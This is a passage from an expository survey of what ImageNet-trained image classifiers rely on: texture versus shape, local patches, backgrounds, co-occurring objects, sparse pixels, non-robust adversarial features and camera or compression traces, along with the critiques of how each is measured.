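Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the texture claim famous in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories, and kept only those that four standard networks classified correctly. They then used *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict images*, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another. The best known shows a cat with an elephant's skin.

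The score for such a test is called *shape bias*. If $n_{\text{shape}}$ answers match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ answers match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network that became the standard test subject), and 17.2% for VGG-16.

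Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its top five guesses included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data and was not built into the network. This agrees with the work on availability, because the network learns a harder signal when the easy one stops predicting the label.

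### A classifier that ignores arrangement

The third early result came from a network that cannot use global shape at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that no part of it could combine information from more than a small square of the picture. They called the result BagNet and built versions with squares of 9, 17 and 33 pixels a side. BagNet turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x_p)$, weighs them to get the patch's evidence for every label, and averages over all $P$ patches:

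$$z_k(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_k \cdot \phi(x_p)$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$ and $w_k$ is the set of weights for that label. The formula does not include the position of a patch, so BagNet would score a picture of five loose wheels higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture, BagNet had the right label in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet's test pictures. With 17-pixel patches it matched AlexNet, at 80.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. A program that never puts the parts together can therefore label most ImageNet pictures correctly by this measure, which makes it less surprising that training produces little knowledge of global shape. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the 9-pixel BagNet on the repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%, against 70.0% on ordinary photographs.

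BagNet's formula also shows which patches supplied the evidence. Many were recognisable parts, such as eyes, legs, beaks and typewriter keys. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence was often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet shows that local evidence is enough for ImageNet, but this evidence is not all texture, since a 33-pixel patch can contain a good deal of local shape, such as an eye or a finger.

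To test whether ordinary networks work the same way as BagNet, Brendel and Bethge covered parts of a picture. If covering one patch lowers BagNet's score for a label by $a$ and covering a distant patch lowers it by $b$, covering both lowers it by exactly $a + b$, because BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. It also kept 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1%, on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into a texture, which people found much harder to recognise. The deeper networks that replaced it, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, were further from adding up evidence this way, so "bag of local features" describes them less well than it describes VGG-16.

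### What the cue-conflict images measure

Those results date from 2018 and 2019, and the cue-conflict test was the standard way to compare models for years afterwards. Its images have several faults, most of which bias networks towards the texture answer.

Some of the texture images Geirhos and colleagues used also contain shapes. For manufactured objects, they used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" to the "bottle texture" may have recognised the shape of a bottle. Tom Burgert and three co-authors make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They add that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies more of the picture than the shape does. The experiments with circles and squares suggest that this difference in area alone would make a network favour texture.

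The background affects measured shape bias. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on a version of the images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised it, although the networks were unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where the networks' preference for texture was weaker when textures were cut to the object's silhouette, though the researchers thought those pictures harder to interpret.

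Many of the cue-conflict images are also hard to interpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. On the cue-conflict images, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On the researchers' new set of images, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture. If people cannot agree on which texture an image shows, the image is a poor test of whether a network relies more on texture than on shape.

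#### What a ratio hides

The formula for shape bias is also flawed because it ignores how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. This appears to happen with adversarial training, a method that makes networks more resistant to tiny malicious changes to a picture. Kim and colleagues found that it raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images but did not make networks any better at using shape on the researchers' own images.

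The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. Researchers usually score a network only on the 16 categories in the test, even if its first choice among 1,000 labels was something else. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the restricted list, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list. With all the labels, about three answers in four matched neither cue and so had no effect on the score.

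Their replacement measures each cue separately. For every test image they find the position $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's full ranking and average the reciprocals:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A label's score is 1 divided by its rank, so a label in second place scores one half. Scoring the shape and texture labels this way gives a sensitivity for each, and a network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. For a standard ResNet-50 this is 0.49, or almost even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

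The even split is partly due to the choice of categories. Half of the 20 have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and half have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. This makes both cues recognizable, but the result is weaker evidence about how networks classify a cat, for which they could use either cue. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks as a group still did better with texture on the new images, identifying 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes.

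### Removing one cue at a time

A network might classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, yet still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore tested networks on images without conflicting cues. They damaged one cue, left the others as intact as they could, and measured how much of its normal accuracy a network kept.

The researchers removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They removed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. Using a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures into 16 categories.

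| Share of normal accuracy kept | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

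ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into small tiles and shuffled (third column). If it relied mainly on texture, it should have done fairly well, because a tile 37 pixels wide still shows the texture of fur. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this look like a preference for texture.

This is a good argument against the pure texture account, but the 80% figure overstates the network's performance. For most categories, the researchers picked the pictures that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. In a check on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape did more harm than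 removing texture in 88% of the categories, but the loss of 38% of the network's accuracy without texture suggests that texture matters too.

The two kinds of damage also differ in severity. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have lowered the network's accuracy far more. Shuffling also adds straight cuts across the picture, which may cause errors in a network that has never seen them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that some training methods damage pictures in similar ways, which may account for part of the gain from 28% to 62%.

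The low score is consistent with BagNet's results, because shuffling 37-pixel tiles cuts through nearly all the 33-pixel patches that the largest BagNet uses. A square of that size placed at random falls wholly inside one tile less than 2% of the time. With the 3 by 3 grid, about a third of the squares stay whole. A network that collected local evidence and ignored its arrangement would therefore lose much of its accuracy on the fine grid and far less on the coarse one, as the standard ResNet-50 did.

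How much a classifier relies on a cue also depends on the subject matter. When the same group trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial pictures, removing texture reduced their performance much more than it reduced the performance of networks trained on everyday photographs. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture may well be a core feature in those pictures. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

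### The same patches in a different order

ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when the tiles are shuffled, so it seldom needs global shape. People keep 97%, so they seldom need it for these pictures either. Testing whether a network *can* use the arrangement of parts requires pictures in which only the arrangement gives the answer.

Doshi and colleagues made such pictures with an image generator. Each *visual anagram* consists of 16 square patches that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, for instance a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures therefore have the same colours and surface patterns. There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs for which it names both animals correctly. Guessing would give about 1%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give the same answer to both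 pictures, so it would score zero.

| Network | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches | 3%, 1% and 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled pictures | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on pictures without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match pictures with captions | 78% |

Moving the patches creates new joins between them, and a network might have recognised the animals from those joins alone. BagNet's scores are a check on this, because BagNet can detect small details at the joins, yet it scored close to chance.

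ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, but their scores on the anagrams differ by a factor of more than three.

Training on repainted pictures, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, made little or no difference to the anagram score. When Doshi and colleagues traced which pixels had influenced such a network, they found small fragments rich in texture, not whole objects. So a network can have a high shape bias because it has learned to rely less on surface texture, and still not combine an object's parts into a whole shape.

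The anagrams look like paintings, and a network trained only on photographs might fail on them for that reason. Doshi and colleagues made a further comparison that makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They measured how similar a network's internal descriptions of two pictures were. In ResNet-50, the descriptions of two different animals made of the same patches were more similar than those of two animals of the same kind made of different patches, right up to the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, the two animals of the same kind had the more similar descriptions, and by the end sharing patches made no difference.

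They also looked for the mechanism in DINOv2, a vision transformer, by restricting which patches could exchange information, one layer at a time. The anagram score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could draw only on neighbours one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant patches. The restriction to neighbours did less harm to ViT-B/16, which had less of the ability to begin with.

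### What survives of the texture claim

The claim that ImageNet-trained networks classify by texture instead of shape is now doubtful. Its main evidence came from images that favoured texture in several ways, and a standard ResNet-50 shows no clear bias towards either on images with more balanced cues. The opposite claim, in the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper, also goes beyond its evidence, since removing only part of the texture reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy across ImageNet by more than a third.

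The evidence that older networks rely heavily on small local structure is much stronger. VGG-19 recognised silhouettes with their parts rearranged, VGG-16 added up distant patches almost independently, and ResNet-50 did badly both when shuffling broke up its local evidence and when the answer depended only on the arrangement. These tests have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction. The dispute between texture and local shape hardly matters for the leopard-print sofa. A rosette is a small shape that repeats across a surface, so a network that relies on either texture or local shape could mistake the sofa for a big cat.

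Results for the newest models in these studies depend on the measure. On the cue-conflict images, OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, shows no clear preference for shape. On Kim and colleagues' images, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 both prefer shape, and the more accurate versions of each are better at using both shape and texture. CLIP loses about as much accuracy as people do when local shape is removed, and the best models approach the human score on the anagrams. Modern training alone does not guarantee near-human results, since EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape.

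## Signals outside the object and signals people cannot see

Fur, beaks and outlines belong to the animal in the picture, but a classifier that uses whatever separates the labels should also pick up signals that don't, such as the ground under the animal's feet or the way the camera saved the file. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that because training rewards only accuracy, classifiers tend to use "any" available signal, including ones that make no sense to people. Classifiers don't always use every useful signal, since gradient starvation can make a network ignore one when an easier one is present. The claim worth testing is that they can use any kind of signal, however faint or far from the object.

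### Animals in unfamiliar places

At least one commercial classifier has failed to recognize cows on beaches. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave Clarifai's service three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, its top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the other, the closest label it gave was "mammal".

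Three photographs are weak evidence, so they also ran a controlled test with *camera traps*, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the framing, and each camera's background hardly changes between pictures. The pictures came from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and showed 15 kinds of animal, including coyotes and bobcats. They took a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations. Then they tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same ten locations, and on pictures from nine other locations. It mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

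The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a shortage of familiar animals probably doesn't explain the difference. But each location had its own mix, so a network that recognised the place could make a good guess at the animal from that alone.

A new location also brings a different camera angle, different lighting and sometimes a different type of camera. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the wider scene accounted for part of it, although cropping also makes every picture easier to classify. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, and the cropped pictures still contained some of the background and the effects of the lighting and the camera.

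### Separating the object from its background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, fish and musical instrument, and trained networks on pictures with the object removed, leaving only the background. These networks classified ordinary pictures correctly 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained only on objects against black classified 23% of the pictures without objects correctly, so the size of the removed area gives some information about the category, but too little to explain the whole result.

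This shows that backgrounds contain a usable signal, but not that ordinary networks use it. To find out, they pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same category, and then onto one from a random category. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference between them measures the effect of the background's category:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same category}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random category}}$$

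The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine categories. The ImageNet networks still classified 56% to 78% of the pictures correctly on random backgrounds, so they depended mainly on the object.

In the same work, the researchers found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's category. This is a worst-case figure, because they could try many backgrounds on each object and needed only one to work. They also report that about 35% of pictures *require* their background, meaning that the network got the original right but failed when the object was on a random background. A random background usually belongs to the wrong category, so it may have misled the network even when the network had not needed the original background.

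More accurate networks were better at guessing the category from the background alone, but they were also less affected by a wrong background. A network that extracts more information from the background therefore does not necessarily depend on it more.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded how well objects matched their backgrounds on a scale instead of classing backgrounds as right or wrong. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with an image-generating model, and pasted in objects ranging from close relatives of the original to things quite unlike it. All 35 models they tested, including recent transformers and models trained with captions, were less accurate on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones, by 9 to 19 percentage points. For some backgrounds, accuracy rose as the match got worse. These were more often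 scenes with traces of people than scenes of nature.

The researchers took their scale from the models, counting two categories as close if ten trained classifiers give them similar weights in their final layer. When they measured distance by word meanings or by a dictionary's hierarchy of nouns, the curves looked different. Backgrounds therefore interfere more when they suggest a category that classifiers treat as unlike the object, which may not be the same as a scene that a person would find unlikely.

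With the object removed, six representative models still gave the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This number calls for some caution because the filled-in area may still contain hints of the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling holes with a trained model because the model might learn that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and paint one there. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which should catch an obvious insect but not a faint hint of one.

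Bersch and colleagues looked at which label each patch of a picture suggested in one vision transformer. In some of the pictures the network got wrong, many patches favoured the right object, but the final answer did not. The network made these errors because it failed to combine the evidence it had, not because the background hid the animal. Bersch and colleagues then used the patches to re-rank the labels, which raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the pictures they designed the method for.

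### The bird feeder without a hummingbird

A cut-out dog pasted onto a lawn never occurs in nature, so a classifier's response to the image may be due to the editing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided this problem by looking for real photographs that contain something that usually appears with an object, but not the object itself.

They first had to find the companions. Just before the final scores, a network describes each picture as a list of numbers $\phi_j(x)$, and the score for label $k$ is a weighted sum of them. Neuhaus and colleagues took the weighted terms for all the training pictures of one category and computed the directions in which they varied most. The score then splits into a constant and one contribution from each direction $l$:

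$$z_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

For hummingbirds, one direction represented bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. For each category, a person looked at ten directions, each shown with the training pictures that scored highest on it and an artificial image that the computer had adjusted to raise $\alpha_l$. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 companions in 230 categories remained.

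The researchers then sorted nine million photographs from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and kept those that showed the companion without the object. Four networks labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". So a companion can mislead a network even if most training pictures do not contain it.

The networks made some of these mistakes even when a correct label was available. Some of the bird feeders they labeled "hummingbird" had bees on them, and "bee" is on the list of labels in ImageNet's contest version. Networks also labeled fountains "fireboat" because of the jets of water, although "fountain" is on the list. For a feeder without bees, "hummingbird" is a sensible guess, because the list has no label for a bird feeder and a classifier must choose something from it, but a score above 0.8 is hard to defend.

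The lack of a category for the companion object may explain some of these mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 companions, such as the feeders that appear with hummingbirds, and measured how well a network's score separated them from real pictures of the category. A result of 1 means that every real hummingbird scores higher than every feeder, and 0.5 means that the score can't separate them. A vision transformer trained on 1,000 categories averaged 0.85. Another of the same design averaged 0.93 after training on the larger ImageNet, whose roughly 21,000 categories include bird feeders and eucalyptus. These results don't measure how often the networks fail on ordinary photographs, because the collection included only pictures that had fooled at least two of four networks.

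A test set from the same distribution is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it contains hummingbirds at feeders, where the feeder helps, and hardly any feeders without birds. A developer who knows about the companion can subtract its contribution whenever $\alpha_l$ is positive. For a network that the researchers had used to find the companions, this raised the average from 0.63 to 0.76. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, partly because the network had been classifying some test pictures correctly when the object wasn't in view. For more modern networks, the gain was usually less than 0.01.

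### Fifty pixels

People can see a bird feeder, but the remnants that Carter and colleagues studied, with 95% of the picture masked, look like scattered dots. A CIFAR-10 picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so the remaining 5% is about 51 pixels. The researchers chose them by *backward selection*, repeatedly masking the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. ImageNet pictures are too big to mask one pixel at a time, so they masked pixels in batches and kept 10%. In the smallest sets they found that kept an ImageNet network at least 90% confident, the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were pieces of sky.

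Confidence in such a remnant might mean very little, because networks are often confident about meaningless images and a picture that is 95% blank is unlike anything in the training set. The remnants also depended heavily on the network that chose them. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, but another ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

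To check whether the remnants carry information about the labels or only exploit one network's quirks, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the remnants of the training pictures alone. They then tested these networks on the remnants of the test pictures. If the link between remnants and labels existed only inside the old network, a new one could memorise the training remnants but would do no better than chance on the test remnants.

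| Pixels available in CIFAR-10 pictures | Who classified them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures | 95.2% |
| 5%, by backward selection | ResNet-18 trained on such remnants | 95.0% |
| 5%, at random | ResNet-18 trained on such remnants | 51.3% |
| 5%, by backward selection | Four people, without practice | 19.2% |

On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% remnants scored 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the same design trained on whole pictures.

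The remnants do predict the labels, but some of the information may come from the way the pixels were selected. A trained network had processed each whole picture, including the test pictures, and kept the pixels that best supported its own prediction. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the bottom for trucks, a new network could predict the label from the positions of the kept pixels, although nobody could do this from the original picture without the old network. The researchers guarded against one form of this by selecting pixels for the old network's prediction instead of the true label, but this changes little because the two agree about 95% of the time.

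The random pixels don't have this problem, because no network chose them. Fifty-one pixels chosen at random were enough for 51% accuracy, five times the accuracy of guessing. This is lower than 95%, but it is better evidence that small pictures contain plenty of label information in places where people wouldn't look.

### Patterns too small to notice

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a picture's pixels that is too small for people to notice but makes a network mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these perturbations alter real features that predict the label in ordinary pictures and that a tiny change can reverse. Many researchers had thought the perturbations exploited flaws in networks.

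With two labels, $y = +1$ or $-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the condition on the left but not the one on the right. To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else could help:

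1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick a new label at random, say "cat".
3. Search among all pictures within a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ of the dog for the one to which the network most confidently gives the label "cat".
4. Store this altered picture under the label "cat". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
5. Do the same for the whole training set, and train a new network from scratch on the result.
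6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary, unaltered pictures well. It could not have learned to do this from the visible animals in its training pictures, because the labels had been chosen at random, regardless of the animal shown. Only the tiny alterations predicted the labels. Real photographs of cats must therefore contain patterns similar to the ones that the procedure had added to the dogs. The old network must respond to those patterns too, because adding them changed its answer.

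In a harsher version, the new label follows a fixed rule, so that every dog is labeled a cat, for example. Visible features now predict the stored labels well, but a network that relied on them would call every dog in the test a cat. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that these features lead to wrong answers on the test, and that the networks learned the small patterns anyway.

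One objection to the experiment is that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs* is therefore too sweeping. This hardly affects the argument here, which requires only that some faint patterns predict labels, and the successful training shows that some do.

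Goh objects that the definitions allow a feature that combines a robust, useful one with a fragile, useless one to count as useful and non-robust, though its usefulness comes entirely from the part that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues accept this as a fault in the formal framework, but answer that networks trained on such features would have failed on the ordinary test pictures. That seems right, since the random labels had removed any help from the visible part.

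As with Carter's pixels, the alterations might carry knowledge from the old network. For a related pair of training sets, Ilyas and colleagues found the same results when the new network had a different design from the old one, so the alterations were not just a code for the old network's weights.

### Traces of the camera and the file

A computer generated the perturbations, but photographs also acquire faint patterns that nobody added deliberately. One old way to look for these patterns is to ignore the object. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how Model and Shamir, in 2015, cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in several standard collections. If a program can tell the categories apart using only these patches, the pictures must differ in how people made them.

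*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined such differences in large modern collections. A camera or website usually saves a photograph as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. One setting controls how much detail is lost, and another controls how coarsely the file stores colour. People rarely notice the results. The researchers measured how strongly these settings are associated with the labels using *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It was only 0.047 in the 1,000-category ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version, but networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the settings. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the two collections also differ in size and labels.

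So they controlled the link between compression and label themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Then they recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p = 0$, the compression carries no information about the label. At $p = 1$, it narrows the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45, so a network must still use the object to identify the category.

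To see how far compression interferes with recognition, they labelled each test picture by finding the training pictures that the network described most similarly. In one round, the training pictures of the correct category shared the test picture's JPEG setting and all the others had a different one. In the other round they reversed this. The difference in accuracy is the distraction score:

$$\Delta = \left|A_{\text{right category shares the setting}} - A_{\text{wrong categories share the setting}}\right|$$

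A network that ignored compression would score zero. As $p$ rose, ResNet-50 networks became more distracted and, when the link was strong, worse at recognising objects in ordinary test pictures. But their accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen the shortcut as an improvement. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, which were not part of the manipulation, so they had apparently become more sensitive to faint traces in general.

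For captioned photographs, the researchers used the settings recorded by the camera. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that some topics go with particular settings. Football photographs, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of building plots, presumably because the photographer stands at the edge of the pitch. From these pictures they built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the strength of the link between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects. Weakening the link usually reduced the camera's effect, but how accurately the settings could be read from the networks' descriptions of the images followed no clear pattern.

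These experiments were designed to exaggerate the link, and the effect in ordinary ImageNet training is modest. Stojnić and colleagues tried to reduce that effect in two ways. They blurred training pictures, changed their colours or turned them grey. They also added a corrective layer to a finished network and trained it to stop a second classifier from working out the JPEG settings from the layer's output.

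| ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet | Object accuracy | Distraction by JPEG settings | By resizing | By type of camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour changes and grey in training | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrective layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The corrective layer made the network less sensitive to cameras, although it was trained only on JPEG settings. Changing the training pictures also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. This gain may have little to do with camera traces, because sketches should differ less from training pictures when some of those are grey or blurred.

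In some kinds of picture, the faint signal lowers accuracy even on a same-distribution test. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied pictures classified by their fine patterns, such as tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. They split each picture into components ranging from broad, gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, and removed the broadest few before training. Accuracy on held-back pictures rose by up to 10%, compared with only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The networks had relied on the broad components, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects, even though the fine detail predicted the label better.

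The same pattern appeared in Shah's artificial data, where an easy but less reliable feature lowered accuracy. Classifiers can use any signal that separates the labels, but they do not always use every one, and these networks neglected a better signal than the one they used.

### Which collection a picture came from

If the way people gather and process pictures leaves traces, a network should be able to tell one collection from another. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested this with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three large internet collections whose makers wanted them to be varied. They trained a network on a million pictures from each, with the name of the collection as the label. The network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Liu and He invite readers to sort 21 of the pictures themselves and describe the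 task as challenging for people.

Less powerful networks could also tell the collections apart. AlexNet scored 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. As a check, Liu and He divided a single collection at random and trained networks to tell the parts apart. With enough pictures, the networks could not do this, as expected, because the only way to do it is to memorise every picture. With real collections, more training pictures made the networks more accurate on new ones.

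The idea of testing whether a classifier can tell image collections apart is older than deep learning. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts how Torralba and Efros showed that simple classifiers could do this using summaries of edges and layout, and how researchers have since applied the test to licence plates and to brain scans from 15 public sources.

It is less clear what the networks detect. They may detect content, since people upload different things to Flickr, the source of YFCC, than to Wikipedia. Liu and He favour an explanation like this, because what a network learns from naming collections is of some use for recognising objects. The networks may instead detect how the images were processed, which Stojnić's results make plausible. The scores fit both explanations. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of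 them. The other four are the ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same crawl of the web. A network that recognised the third collection perfectly and could only guess between those two would score 67%, and the four scores lie between 63% and 72%. So networks seem to recognise the source of the images, whether by content or by processing.

When a developer pools images from several sources, such as X-rays from different hospitals, and the mix of categories differs between sources, an image's source predicts its label. Even a tiny network can identify the source from the image.

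### Whether these signals are errors

All of these signals predict the labels in the data where researchers found them. Carter and colleagues call their remnants valid statistical patterns of the benchmark. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well, and that the vulnerability to tiny changes is a problem only from a human point of view. On this account, a network that labels a feeder "hummingbird" has done what it was trained to do, and a person who calls the label an error has a different task in mind.

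This is correct about training, because the loss contains nothing about birds. But the person's task is not an arbitrary preference. People wrote the labels to describe what was in the pictures, and someone who needs to count hummingbirds can't count feeders instead, however often the two appear together in ImageNet.

It is harder to say whether a signal is a shortcut when the classifier's purpose varies. A biologist who will never move the ten cameras may want a network that has learned each location, and a 19% error rate fairly describes its work there. If she buys an eleventh camera, what the network learned about those locations becomes a shortcut. Camera and compression traces are a nuisance for naming objects, but Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to them were better at telling generated pictures from real ones, a task for which the traces are close to being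 the core feature.

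## How human recognition differs, and where it does not

The claim that networks rely on signals a person would not use is also a claim about how people recognise things. "Analysing an image as a human does" can mean naming objects by their shape, recognising an object from its parts and their arrangement, or working out what scene would have produced the image. A network could acquire any one of these abilities without the others.

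### Shape, parts and scenes

The evidence for shape comes largely from naming experiments. In 1988, Landau, Smith and Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a new object with a made-up name, and asked which other objects had the same name. All three groups went by shape more than by size or texture. The preference grew with age, and in the children it was much weaker when they were asked, without a name, which objects "go together". The researchers concluded that the preference comes from learning language and not from perception in general.

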